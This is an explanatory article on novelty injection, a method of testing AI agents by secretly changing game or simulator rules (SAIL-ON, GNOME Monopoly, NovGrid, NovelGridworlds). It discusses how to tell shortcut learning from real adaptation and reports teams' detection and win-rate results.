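# Testing AI agents by changing their environment: novelty injection in open-world learning

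## What novelty injection is and what it can show

Novelty injection is a way of testing AI agents, which are programs that observe an environment and choose actions in it to reach a goal. A tester lets an agent become competent in one environment, changes something its behaviour depends on, usually without telling it, and measures whether the agent notices, recovers or keeps failing. The environment is typically a game or a simulator, because its rules are far easier to change than those of a real road or factory. The method developed within open-world learning, the study of agents that must keep working when their environment changes in ways they weren't prepared for.

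Ordinary tests draw their tasks from the same source as the training, so an agent will score the same whether it learned what causes success or something that merely accompanied success every time. Changing the environment can reveal which it learned. But the change can also just make the task harder, in which case a low score is weak evidence about what the agent had learned.

### Open-world learning and novelty

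*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) defines the learning problem for an agent whose expertise, programmed or learned, supports acceptable performance in some range of environments. The agent then gets limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes make it perform worse. It must find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would make its performance acceptable again. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle, built for coastal water near the surface, that enters a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, sonar reflections come back distorted, and upward currents from a volcanic vent disturb its course.

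The word "limited" matters because reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and reward, could in principle cope with an altered environment but typically needs millions of runs, which an underwater vehicle does not get. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, also exclude adaptation that goes through developers. If a maker of self-driving cars collects data from its fleet, retrains the software and ships a new version, the cars have not adapted by themselves.

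Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, writes that the phrase "open world" has led some researchers to treat the problem as entirely unconstrained, which he calls unrealistic. If anything might have changed, an agent could never work out what did from a handful of observations. Rapid repair is conceivable only because most of the environment stays the same, so the agent can revise one part of its expertise and keep the rest.

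Langley describes a novelty as a transformation of the environment, which may change its spatial setting, the objects in it, the processes that act on them, or the constraints that govern both. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, instead defined a novelty as a situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption in the agent's model of the external world. The two definitions can classify the same transformation differently, because it may violate an assumption of one agent and none of another's. A workable definition for testing combines the two by treating a novelty as a change that violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world or in its strategy. For example, a loaded die would be a novelty to an agent that assumes fair dice, but a run of bad luck would not.

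The most careful formal treatment is *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021). It starts from the fact that an agent never has direct access to the world. A world state $w$ passes through a "perceptual operator" $P$ (sensors and any processing outside the agent) and reaches the agent as an observation $x = P(w)$. The agent combines $x$ with its internal state, moves to a new one and acts. Novelty can therefore occur in three places. $E$ is the record of all world states the agent has met so far. $D_w$ and $D_o$ measure how dissimilar two states are for the task at hand, $D_w$ in the world and $D_o$ in what the agent can observe.

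- A state $w'$ is a **world novelty** if it differs enough from everything in the record: $\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w$, where $\delta_w$ is a threshold that depends on the task.
- It is an **observation novelty** if the same holds for what comes through the sensors: $\min_{w \in E} D_o(w, w') > \delta_o$.
- It is an **agent novelty** if the agent itself, on receiving $x$, either enters an internal state reserved for new things or cannot match $x$ to any state it has.

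Three terms describe cases where novelty appears in one of these places but not in another. An imperceptible novelty exists in the world but not in the observations, so the agent cannot react to it directly. An ignored novelty exists in the world or the observations, but the agent treats it as familiar. A faux novelty is a false alarm, such as one caused by a transmission glitch when the scene has not changed.

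None of these definitions mentions performance. Boult and colleagues measure performance separately, through regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action, $R(x,a) = \ell(x,a) - \ell(x,a^*)$. Their example shows why the separation is useful. It uses CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. Their agent chose each push by simulating one step ahead, with fixed values for gravity, the length of the pole and the strength of the push. They then changed those values in the environment but not in the agent's model. Somewhat to their surprise, the agent balanced the pole just as well after reasonable changes to any of the three, even though its model of the physics was now wrong. A steady sideways force on the cart did worsen performance, because it changed which push was best. Once that force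 exceeded the force of the push, the pole fell whatever the agent did.

A tester who looked only at scores would see no drop after the change in gravity and might credit the agent with adapting, which it was not built to do. The tester would also see scores collapse under the strongest sideways force and might blame the agent, even though no agent could do the task. Measuring regret guards against the second mistake, because when every action fails, the best possible score is as low as the agent's and regret is zero.

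### SAIL-ON and its eight levels of novelty

DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) announced the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023. Ted Senator, its manager, asked readers to imagine someone changing the rules of chess mid-game. He asked whether an AI system would work out that the board had grown, that rooks now moved like bishops, or that the aim was now to capture all the opponent's pawns. According to Holder and colleagues, DARPA selected ten teams to build agents and six to build tests. The interactive tests used Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and ViZDoom (a first-person shooting game). Other tests measured how well agents recognised images and human activities.

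The programme's most consequential decision was to have separate people design the agents and the novelties, and to keep the novelties secret from the agent designers. When one team does both jobs, it knows which change is coming and may, deliberately or not, build the agent to handle it. However, Holder and colleagues concede that secrecy makes results difficult for peer reviewers to verify.

Boult and colleagues also raise an objection in principle, which no firewall removes. They contend that any procedure for generating novelties must be incomplete, because the worlds it can produce and the transformations it can apply form a closed set. This seems logically right but less damaging as a criticism of testing. A novelty test needs a change that the agent and its designers didn't prepare for, and a change can meet that requirement even if somebody else wrote it down in advance. The objection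 does limit how far results generalize, because handling every novelty on a list doesn't show that an agent can handle novelties outside it.

The programme sorted novelties into a hierarchy to make the list broad. Langley records nine varieties in the 2019 version, and after several revisions there were eight. Holder and colleagues give a chess example for each.

1. **Objects:** things without a will of their own change, as when the board gains columns.
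2. **Agents:** other actors change, as when the opponent adopts a new opening strategy.
3. **Actions:** the outward behaviour of other actors changes, as when the opponent takes more time over each move.
4. **Relations:** static relations between things change, as when rooks and bishops swap starting positions.
5. **Interactions:** the effects of things on each other change, as when capturing an opponent's piece also removes one's own.
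6. **Environment:** something independent of any particular piece changes, as when all pieces slide forward one square every three turns.
7. **Goals:** what other actors are trying to achieve changes; the chess example is a new rule that a player must capture one piece of each type to win.
8. **Events:** a new sequence of changes occurs without anyone's direct choice, as when captured pieces return to the game after a delay.

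The hierarchy classifies a change by the part of the world it alters. This helps testers cover different kinds of change, and by the end of the programme every agent had to face all eight types in three domains and a further military one. However, the classification is a poor guide to what an agent's failure means. A slower opponent makes no difference to an agent that ignores timing, but may disrupt one that has learned to use the opponent's pauses as a signal. Langley made a similar point before the programme's evaluations began, noting that recolouring a landscape may have no effect on an agent that collects objects in it, while changing the objects' density may affect every action that handles them.

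Langley also predicted that agents would recover more easily from changes to the categories and attributes of objects than from changes to interactions and capabilities. Changes that apply everywhere were predicted to hurt performance more than local ones but allow faster recovery. For example, thicker water affects every movement an underwater vehicle makes, so every movement provides data about the change. Both predictions are plausible, but testing them requires a way to compare the difficulty of different changes, and Holder and colleagues report that no clear set of variables determines a task's difficulty in advance. Difficulty also depends heavily on the agent.

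### The standard trial

The basic unit of measurement is the trial, a sequence of unchanged tasks followed by changed ones. SAIL-ON established the following procedure, though details vary between test environments.

1. The agent learns on unchanged tasks until it performs acceptably. A baseline agent, a strong system with no machinery for handling novelty, trains on the same material.
2. The trial opens with more unchanged tasks. The scores on these fix the level against which the tester measures any later fall.
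3. At a point unknown to the agent, the tester switches to changed tasks.
4. Every task from there to the end of the trial contains the novelty. The agent keeps working and reports when it believes the novelty appeared.
5. The tester returns the agent to its initial state and runs another trial with the switch at a different point, many times over.

The switch in step 3 is hidden from the agent, but some tests disclose the novelty. Gamage and colleagues, who test agents in a version of Angry Birds, run both kinds of evaluation. In the "informed" one, they tell the agent when the novelty appears and score only its recovery. In the "uninformed" one, they do not tell the agent, and they score detection as well as recovery. A good result in the informed evaluation does not establish that the agent would have noticed the change unaided.

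Varying when the novelty appears from trial to trial keeps the agent from expecting it at a fixed point, such as the fiftieth task, but makes results harder to combine across trials. Langley proposed plotting performance over time and marking each novelty on the curve, which should dip after each one and then climb. If novelties arrive at random times, the dips do not line up across trials, and stretching the segments to align them would lose information about how fast the agent adapted. He suggested separately measuring how long the agent takes to detect a novelty and how quickly it improves afterward.

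The baseline agent provides a comparison. If its performance doesn't drop after the switch, the change was harmless to an ordinary competent system, and the other agent deserves no credit for handling it. SAIL-ON also revealed what Holder and colleagues call robust agents, which maintain their performance without adapting because their approach never depended on the details that changed. The CartPole agent under altered gravity is an example.

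In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, a 2024 article, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning, and argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile and not merely robust. A robust system withstands adverse events, while an antifragile one, like the immune system, adapts to them quickly and becomes better at handling them. The reset in step 5 makes trials comparable by erasing whatever the agent learned in the previous one, so standard trials can show that an agent survives changes but not that surviving one change prepared it for the next. To test for that, a tester would have to put one agent through several novelties in a row, without resets, and look for shallower dips and quicker recoveries over the series, which Langley's scalloped curve would show.

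### Detecting, diagnosing and recovering

An agent can respond to a novelty in three easily confused ways. It can detect that something has changed, diagnose what has changed, and recover its performance. Langley assigned these to separate parts of an agent. A monitoring part compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic part proposes causes and chooses among them, and a repair part revises the expertise at fault, while another part carries on with the task. If the underwater vehicle keeps veering to the right, the monitoring part detects the veer, and the diagnostic part has to decide whether a cross-current or a misaligned propeller is causing it. The repair depends on that diagnosis, since a better model of the current will not correct for a misaligned propeller.

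SAIL-ON's results do not fit very well with the view that each ability supports the next. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) takes this view, saying that an agent must detect and characterise novelties in order to accommodate them. But Holder and colleagues report that agents' performance after a novelty did not directly depend on how accurately they detected it. The teams' methods for diagnosing novelties also did not significantly improve the agents' ability to adapt.

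An agent can perform well after a change it has not identified. A robust agent has nothing to recover from. Another agent could, at least in principle, keep adjusting to whatever earns points, and so adapt to new rules without knowing what changed. An agent may also identify a change correctly and not know how to respond. The finding covers one programme's agents, working mostly in simulated tasks where failure meant losing a game and then playing another, and it does not show that diagnosis is useless in general. It does mean that a tester has to measure each ability separately, because one cannot be inferred from another.

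Some changes are easier to detect than others. Gamage and colleagues point out that detecting a novelty is trivial when it stops the old solution from working, because the agent need only check whether its usual solution still succeeds. That check can't detect a novelty that leaves the old solution intact.

### Keys, colours and locks

Whether the old solution still works after the change also determines what we can conclude from an agent's failure. In a hypothetical example, agents learn to get through a door. Every training room contains a notched yellow key, which opens the door, and a smooth grey key, which doesn't. Two agents reach a perfect score, but one has learned to carry the notched key and the other to carry the yellow object. Testing them in more rooms of the same kind would not distinguish them.

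Now the tester repaints the keys, so that the notched key is grey and the smooth key is yellow. This is a *correlate change* because it alters a feature that accompanied success in training but did not cause it. The agent that carries the notched key still gets through, but the agent that carries the yellow object now brings the smooth key and cannot open the door. Greater difficulty cannot explain this failure, because the solution from training still works step for step. The agent failed because it had learned a *shortcut*, a rule that succeeds in training by relying on a correlate instead of the cause.

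Suppose the tester keeps the colours the same but changes the lock, so that the smooth key now opens the door instead of the notched one. This is a *mechanism change*, a change in what causes what. Both agents pick up the notched yellow key, as before, and fail. Neither could have done better on the first attempt, because nothing visible in the room had changed.

| Room | Notched key | Smooth key | "Carry the key" | "Carry the yellow object" |
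|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | yellow, opens the door | grey | succeeds | succeeds |
| Correlate change | grey, opens the door | yellow | succeeds | fails |
| Mechanism change | yellow | grey, opens the door | fails at first | fails at first |

After the mechanism change, a tester can tell the agents apart only by their later attempts. One agent may try the other key, get through, and go straight to that key in the next room. Another may push the notched key at the lock until the trial ends. This is often the difference a tester cares about, but it concerns the ability to revise a rule, whatever the rule was. The agent with the colour shortcut might return to a perfect score by switching to "carry the grey object", which is another shortcut.

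The rule for reading results follows. **Failure after a correlate change is evidence of a shortcut. Failure after a mechanism change is not, by itself, because an agent without any shortcut would fail too.**

The word "evidence" in the first half of the rule leaves room for doubt, because an agent that has never seen a grey notched key might not recognise it as a key, and might wander about the room without ever touching the yellow one. Colour would then matter to how the agent recognises objects, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent was pursuing yellow things. An agent that carries the yellow smooth key to the door is doing what the colour rule predicts, so leaving something yellow in the room as bait helps distinguish the two cases. Passing the test shows that the agent doesn't rely on colour, but it may still rely on something else, such as the corner of the room where the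 working key always lay.

A test that changes several things at once and reports a single score can reward reliance on the shortcut it was meant to expose. Suppose the tester repaints the keys and also refits the lock, so that the smooth key is now yellow and opens the door. The agent with the shortcut still gets through, while the agent that learned the cause brings the wrong key.

The example also shows that a novelty's effect on performance can depend on which optimal agent is tested, a choice the formal framework leaves open. Boult and colleagues measure this effect by taking an agent that is optimal in the unchanged world and computing its regret in the changed one. In the room with the keys there are two such agents, and the new paint makes one fail completely without affecting the other. They acknowledge that their measure of dissimilarity also depends on the choice of reference agent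 when no optimal one is available. So a tester can tell from the design of the environment alone whether a change affects a mechanism or a correlate, but whether the change does any harm also depends on the agent.

Failures after a mechanism change can still be informative, but the tester needs more than the score to interpret them. The changed task must have a solution, unlike the CartPole task with a sideways force that no push could counter. The agent must also have had enough attempts to discover what changed. And because nobody can yet calculate how hard a novelty is, the tester needs to compare the agent with another agent, or a person, facing the same change. This is one reason Gamage and colleagues also gave their altered Angry Birds tasks to human players. If people recover within a few attempts and an agent never does, the tester has good grounds for attributing the failure to the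 agent's limited capacity to adapt. Only a correlate change would test whether the agent had also been relying on a shortcut.

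## Monopoly with altered rules

For SAIL-ON's board-game test, outside teams entered agents that played Monopoly in a simulator called GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments). The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute developed GNOME with Purdue University. Monopoly suits this test because people already play it under many "house rules", as Peng, Balloch and Riedl note in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), and the game usually still works when its rules change.

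Four players move around a board of 40 squares by the total of two dice. They buy properties they land on and collect rent from anyone who lands there later. A player who owns every property of one colour has a monopoly and may build houses and hotels, which raise the rent steeply. Passing the "Go" square earns $200, and the last player left who isn't bankrupt wins. GNOME simplifies the official rules a little; for example, rolling a double has no special effect.

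### Why the teams do not see the changes

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes three separate pieces of software. The simulator runs the game and gets each player's decisions from its agent. Outside teams write the agents under test. The novelty generator alters the board or the rules before a game begins. Kejriwal and Thomas published the simulator and an example generator for practice, but kept the generator used for evaluations secret.

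Keeping the changes secret stops a team from designing an agent for them. It also prevents what Kejriwal and Thomas call model-selection bias. A team that knew the changes could build twenty agents, test them all and submit the best, but part of that agent's score would come from happening to suit those changes.

*An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much secrecy matters. When the team chose the novelties itself, its agent detected between 84% and 100% of them, depending on the type. When outside evaluators chose them, the agent correctly detected 72% of one type, 31% of another and 23% of a third. The team's own tests were a poor guide to the outside result, but secrecy need not explain the whole gap, because the evaluators' changes may have been harder to detect and their measure also penalised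 false alarms.

Kejriwal and Thomas did not keep the novelties completely secret. They periodically released a few used ones to help teams improve, and they trusted teams not to have their agents exploit cues in the software. They also ran each agent before the formal evaluation to check for crashes. An agent whose code lists eight colours might crash on a ninth, and evaluators would learn nothing about its strategy from the crash.

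### What a third die changes

A GNOME demonstration at a conference in late 2020 let visitors raise the number of dice from two to as many as five. A third die raises the average move from 7 squares to 10.5. If we ignore jail and the cards that move players, a lap of the board takes about 3.8 turns instead of 5.7, and a player's average income from passing Go rises from $35 to $52.50 per turn.

The third die also changes which properties are worth owning. In *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues (2021) wrote three fixed-policy opponents for the simulator, based on strategies of tournament players. One gives high priority to the orange properties. These are good to own because the rules often send players to jail, and the orange properties lie six, eight and nine squares beyond it. With two dice, 14 of the 36 equally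 likely rolls (39%) take a player from jail straight to an orange property. With three dice, 56 of 216 (26%) do.

| Colour group | Squares beyond jail | Chance with two dice | Chance with three dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 1, 3, 4 | 5/36 = 13.9% | 4/216 = 1.9% |
| Orange | 6, 8, 9 | 14/36 = 38.9% | 56/216 = 25.9% |
| Red | 11, 13, 14 | 2/36 = 5.6% | 63/216 = 29.2% |

With the extra die, a player leaving jail is more likely to land on red than on orange. An agent that keeps bidding high for orange is relying on the old two-dice odds. That doesn't mean it had learned a shortcut, because an agent that had worked out those odds perfectly would have the same preference. The extra die is a mechanism change, and the important measure is how soon the agent revises its valuation.

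Kejriwal and Thomas argue that extra dice reduce the expected revenue from a monopoly, because a player is less likely to hit two properties of the same colour on successive turns. With three dice, the chance of moving from Park Place to Boardwalk, two squares on, in one roll falls from 1/36 to zero. The argument is right for each lap of the board but misleading for each turn, because players also complete laps faster. Without jail and cards, they would land on any given square once in 40 turns on average, however many dice they rolled. The rent per turn would therefore stay the same while the income from Go rose by half, making opponents harder to bankrupt.

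### Colours, squares and cash

Colour was only correlated with success in the painted keys example, but in Monopoly it can affect play directly, because it determines which properties a player must own before building. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two dark blue properties. If a tester turns both lime green, the grouping stays the same, and Kejriwal and Thomas expect even an agent that cannot adapt to be unaffected. An agent that failed here would have tied its strategy to the colour blue, so this would be a test for a shortcut. If the tester recolours only Boardwalk, each property becomes its own colour group and its owner can build on it at once, an opportunity a good player should notice.

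Another novelty in the demonstration turned every property green except one group, leaving only two possible monopolies. When the exception was Boardwalk and Park Place, games often never ended, because two players would each own one of the pair and refuse to sell, while the $200 for passing Go kept everyone solvent. Such games have no winner, so a low win rate under this novelty is not evidence that an agent plays badly.

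GNOME can also lengthen or reorder the board. In one example, each of the two tax squares becomes five consecutive tax squares. At $200 a visit and an average move of seven squares, the expected tax per lap rises from about $57 to about $286, which is more than a player earns by passing Go. Spending cash down to a small reserve is sensible on the original board, but an agent that does so here risks bankruptcy. Baker's *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* mentions other changes, such as letting players build without a monopoly or ending the game after 100 turns.

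Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, measured how several rule changes affected a baseline agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent normally won 69% of its games against three identical opponents. For each rule change, they ran three tournaments of 10,000 games and reported the difference in win rate, apparently as a percentage of the original rate, since some of the drops exceed 69%.

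- When every player received $1,000 for passing Go, the agent's win rate fell by 20 to 22%.
- When every player lost $500 for passing Go, it rose by 4 to 5%.
- When every player received $25 at the end of each turn, it fell by 26 to 28%.
- When tenants owed rent only if the owner was in jail, it fell by 99.9%.

The cash rules apply to all players equally, yet generous ones hurt the strongest player and a harsh one helped it. Presumably extra cash protects weak players from rents that would otherwise bankrupt them. If so, the agent's decisions may have been as good as before but given it less of an advantage. Under the rent rule, the agent won fewer than one game in a thousand, far below the one in four expected from luck alone. Either its purchases became ruinous once property earned almost nothing, or most games had no winner, but the win rate alone is not enough to tell which.

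These changes are also not a fair sample of possible rule changes. Bercasio and colleagues looked for changes that substantially affected the baseline agent, and their procedure lets a developer revise or discard those that don't. The size of the average effect is partly due to this selection.

### How an evaluation runs

GNOME's evaluations follow the standard trial, with a tournament of Monopoly games as the sequence of tasks. In one example from Kejriwal and Thomas, the tournament has 40 games and the novelty enters at game 10. The other three players follow fixed policies. Each tournament contains one novelty, but it may vary from game to game. For example, the simulator may randomly choose a number of dice from three to five for each game.

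The evaluators recorded the share of games the agent won before the change, after it, and towards the end of the tournament, when the agent had had time to adjust. They had a library of about 45 to 50 novelties and ran several tournaments for each.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe a later form with 100 games per trial. A detection counts only if the agent reports the novelty after it enters and has raised no false alarm before. For recovery, the evaluators divide the agent's win rate after the change by the baseline agent's win rate before it:

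$$\text{reaction performance} = \frac{W_{\text{agent, after}}}{W_{\text{baseline, before}}}$$

This ratio mixes adaptation with general playing strength. If the baseline wins 65% of its games, an agent whose win rate falls from 90% to 75% after the rules change still scores 115%. The adaptation gap is an agent's success rate on unchanged tasks minus its success rate on changed ones, so it shows the 15-point drop directly.

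### Results from the teams

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues at Arizona State and Tufts, one of several teams that published results, entered an agent that looks one move ahead and scores the resulting position by its assets, expected rents and chances of a monopoly. The agent calculates this score using the prices, rents and dice odds in its current model of the game, so correcting the model immediately changes how it plays. The evaluators sorted novelties into three types: new classes of objects or actions, altered attributes such as rents, and altered representations such as the order of the squares.

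| Novelty | Detected | Win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
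| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The agent failed to detect two thirds of the harder representation novelties, yet won slightly more often than before. This fits the programme's broader finding that performance did not directly depend on detection. On hard class novelties, the agent had an adaptation gap of 48 points. A competitor won 43% of its games in the same category, so the changed games were winnable, and at least part of the gap reflects this agent's limits. The team could not say which limits, because the evaluators kept the novelties hidden even afterwards, which protects later evaluations.

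Thai and colleagues reported an outside evaluation in 2022, but its win rates are the averages of those in the table, so it is not independent confirmation. Its detection rates, however, are lower.

Peng and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, had their agent record the game's rules and fixed facts as a graph and treat any unexpected change in the graph as a novelty. In a blind test by the Information Sciences Institute, the agent detected 73.8% of novelties without a false alarm. In their own tests, the researchers raised the prices of some properties to $1,499, almost all the cash a player starts with, or cut rents to zero. The win rates of two learning agents against a rule-based one dropped from about 48% to about 25%. With retraining, both returned to about 50%, and the agent with the graph recovered faster. This shows that the agents could learn a good strategy for the new rules, but retraining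 between games is an easier test than adapting during them.

The strongest published detection results are in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Evaluators, who this time also knew nothing about how the agent worked, ran at least 600 tournaments of 100 games with more than 60 novelties. The agent detected every novelty in eight of nine conditions and 80% in the ninth, with no false alarms. The win rates are harder to interpret because they differed more between conditions before any rule changed than they shifted within any condition afterwards. Converted from the published ratios, they ranged from 79% to 98% across the nine conditions before the changes, and no condition moved by more than about 7 points after them.

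In internal tests, the team ran the same planning agent with and without the component that handles novelty. Under action novelties, the agent won 83% of games with the component and 76% without it. The figures were 82% and 68% under relation novelties, and 90% and 73% under interaction novelties. Both versions faced the same kinds of altered game, so the difference is better evidence of adaptation than any comparison with the normal rules.

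### Bad luck, a new opponent or a new rule

An agent that starts losing has at least three possible explanations. Chance alone can produce long bad runs. Bercasio and colleagues repeated their 10,000-game tournament 20 times under normal rules, and the number of wins had a standard deviation of 45.66. If every game were an independent draw with a 69.43% chance of winning, the expected figure would be

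$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.6943 \times 0.3057} \approx 46.1.$$

The results varied about as much as pure luck predicts, which is under half a percentage point over 10,000 games. A tournament is far shorter. With 9 games before a change and 31 after it, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 17 points, so even a real fall of 30 points could be mistaken for bad luck. An agent that already knew its long-run win rate would need about 105 games before a fall of 9 points amounted to two standard deviations. The tester can average over hundreds of tournaments, but the agent has only the one it is playing.

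A change of opponent can hurt an agent's performance as much as a change of rule. One of Bonjour and colleagues' learning agents won 70% of its games against the three fixed-policy players. When a stronger learning agent replaced one of those three, the first agent's win rate dropped to 6%. The rules had not changed, so an agent that inferred a new rule from its losses would have been wrong.

For this reason, the successful detectors mostly ignore the score and check individual events against the rules. Thai and colleagues (2023) give the example of a player with $500 who pays the $50 fine to leave jail. The agent expects $450 to remain. If it observes $477, it searches for the fine that would explain the balance and finds $23, so it can detect the change from one payment, regardless of who wins the game.

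Changes to probabilities take more observations to detect, because a fair die can produce any sequence of rolls. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent keeps a running estimate of each face's probability by combining its prior assumption with the rolls it observes. Suppose a loaded die shows a six on a quarter of its rolls instead of a sixth. After about 80 rolls, the expected excess of sixes reaches two standard deviations. Four players make 80 rolls in 20 turns each, so an agent that tracks the rolls can detect the change within one game, while its win record might not show it after a hundred games.

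Checking events can reveal a novelty only if the relevant event occurs. One novelty in the 2023 study requires players to build evenly across a colour group. If it applies only to the green properties, which are expensive and hard to monopolise, an agent may play all 100 games without encountering the rule. Thai and colleagues attribute the 20% of hard relation novelties that their agent missed to such cases. They also acknowledge that the agent has no explicit model of its opponents' strategies, so a rival who changes strategy within the rules doesn't violate any of its expectations.

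## Grid worlds with changed doors, tools and recipes

A grid world is a simulated room divided into squares, where an agent moves around and handles objects. Unlike Monopoly, it has no dice, so luck explains much less of a fall in performance. It is also small enough for a tester to work out the shortest solution before and after a change, and to compare the agent's solution with the shortest one each time. NovGrid changes doors, keys and hazards in navigation tasks. NovelGridworlds and the later NovelGym change the objects and rules in crafting tasks modelled on the video game Minecraft.

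### Doors, keys and lava in NovGrid

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) extends MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds for reinforcement learning. The agent has to reach a green goal square, and on the way it may need to fetch a key, open a door or avoid lava. MiniGrid redraws the grid at the start of every attempt, or episode. NovGrid wraps MiniGrid in software that counts the episodes and draws a changed grid from whichever episode the tester chooses onward. The number of actions and the format of the observations stay the same, so the agent can discover the change only by encountering it.

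The software comes with 11 example novelties. Some change objects, so that a different key opens the door, the door needs two keys, or lava becomes harmless. Others change the agent's actions, for example by making it repeat the "pick up" command or move two squares at a time.

Most of these are mechanism changes. In MiniGrid a key opens doors of its own colour, so colour is part of the cause here, unlike in the example of the painted keys. Moving the goal, a green square, is a correlate change. MiniGrid usually keeps the goal in one place, so an agent can succeed in training by learning to walk to that place without looking for the green square. An agent that still walks there after the goal moves has learned this shortcut. Balloch and colleagues expect an agent trained on randomised grids to lose little performance when the goal moves.

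One experiment changed which key opened the door in a six-by-six grid with two keys. The agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 500,000 steps before the change and 500,000 after it. Its reward fell to about 0.05 right after the change and was 0.22 one episode later. The reward levelled off at 0.8, lower than before the change, after about 300,000 steps. Adapting to the new key therefore took more than half as many steps as the original training.

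Balloch's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), presents a later version of NovGrid and redefines its "resilience" measure. In 2022, resilience meant the agent's score just after the change minus the score of an agent acting at random, so higher was better. In the dissertation, it means the agent's best score before the change minus its score just after, which is close to the adaptation gap, so lower is better.

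### Barrier, shortcut and delta novelties

NovGrid also classifies novelties by how they affect the shortest solution. This classification is more useful for interpreting scores than SAIL-ON's hierarchy because it relates to whether the old solution still works.

| NovGrid's term | Shortest solution | Does the old solution still work? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | becomes longer | no | the door needs two keys instead of one |
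| Shortcut | becomes shorter | often | lava becomes harmless |
| Delta | stays the same length | sometimes | a different key opens the door |

The "no" in the first row follows from the definition, because if the old shortest solution still worked, the new one could not be longer. A shortcut novelty usually, but not always, leaves the old solution intact. For example, an agent that suddenly moves two squares at a time could reach the goal sooner, but it would overshoot if it repeated its old commands.

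The crafting testbeds classify novelties by their effect on the agent's task, not by the length of the solution. NovelGridworlds divides them into beneficial, detrimental and irrelevant ones, and NovelGym calls the last group "nuisance" novelties. A delta novelty is therefore not the same as an irrelevant one. For example, changing the key leaves the solution just as long, but any agent that keeps using the old key will fail.

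NovGrid's "shortcut" is also different from a learned shortcut. An agent that keeps walking around lava after it becomes harmless hasn't discovered the change, but it may understand the old maze perfectly well.

### Succeeding by the old route

Suppose the way around the lava takes 20 steps and the way across it takes 8. Once the lava is harmless, an agent that keeps walking around it still has a 100% success rate and an adaptation gap of zero, so it passes any test that counts only successes. But it takes 12 more steps than necessary. Regret would reflect these extra steps. An agent that looks for changes only when something goes wrong would not notice that the lava had become harmless.

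Whether an agent finds the new route depends on how it explores. Balloch compared 11 exploration methods, all built on PPO, in several environments. In one, lava ended the episode until step 10 million and was harmless afterward. With some methods, the agent found the way across and scored higher than it ever had before the change, but with others it never found the way. Across all the novelties, agents adapted best with methods that encourage varied experience or add randomness to learning. The methods differed much less when the change made the task harder, probably because failure forces every agent to look for something new.

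The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) was one of the weaker methods. It rewards an agent for reaching outcomes it failed to predict, but counts only outcomes that the agent's own actions cause. Balloch suggests this could steer an agent away from a novelty, since the agent did not cause it.

An agent can also be good at one kind of change and poor at another. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) introduced WorldCloner, an agent that learns explicit rules about its environment and revises them when an observation contradicts them. The comparison also included a plain PPO agent and Dreamer, which learns to predict its environment and practises on the predictions. Balloch reports the results, averaged over three runs:

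- When a different key opened the door, Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO.
- When lava became deadly, Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, while PPO never reached the best possible performance.
- When lava became harmless, WorldCloner found the shorter route before PPO did, and Dreamer never found it.

Dreamer may have failed because it still predicted that lava would end the episode. Training on those predictions would only reinforce avoiding lava. WorldCloner had the advantage of learning its rules from a ready-made description of each object's type, colour and position.

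It's not obvious that an agent should be marked down for missing a shortcut novelty, such as lava becoming harmless, because it can only discover the change by stepping in the lava. A test that scores only whether the agent found the new route will favour agents that keep trying this. In a simulator, a failed try ends at most one episode. Where the hazard is real, the sensible amount of retesting depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how often such hazards disappear.

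### Crafting in NovelGridworlds

*NovelGridworlds* (Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, 2021) sets four tasks in a walled room that is ten squares by ten by default. The agent gathers materials and takes them to a crafting table, where it makes a bow in two of the tasks and a pogo stick in the other two. In the harder pogo stick task, it has to turn one log into four planks, two planks into four sticks, and five planks and one stick into a tap for drawing rubber from a tree. The pogo stick takes four sticks, two planks and one piece of rubber.

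Starting at a chosen episode, the tester loads a changed version of the room. The 12 novelties include a fence around useful objects, walls that kill any agent that comes near, an axe that doubles what the agent gets from breaking things, a new "jump" action, and arrows or springs that do nothing useful.

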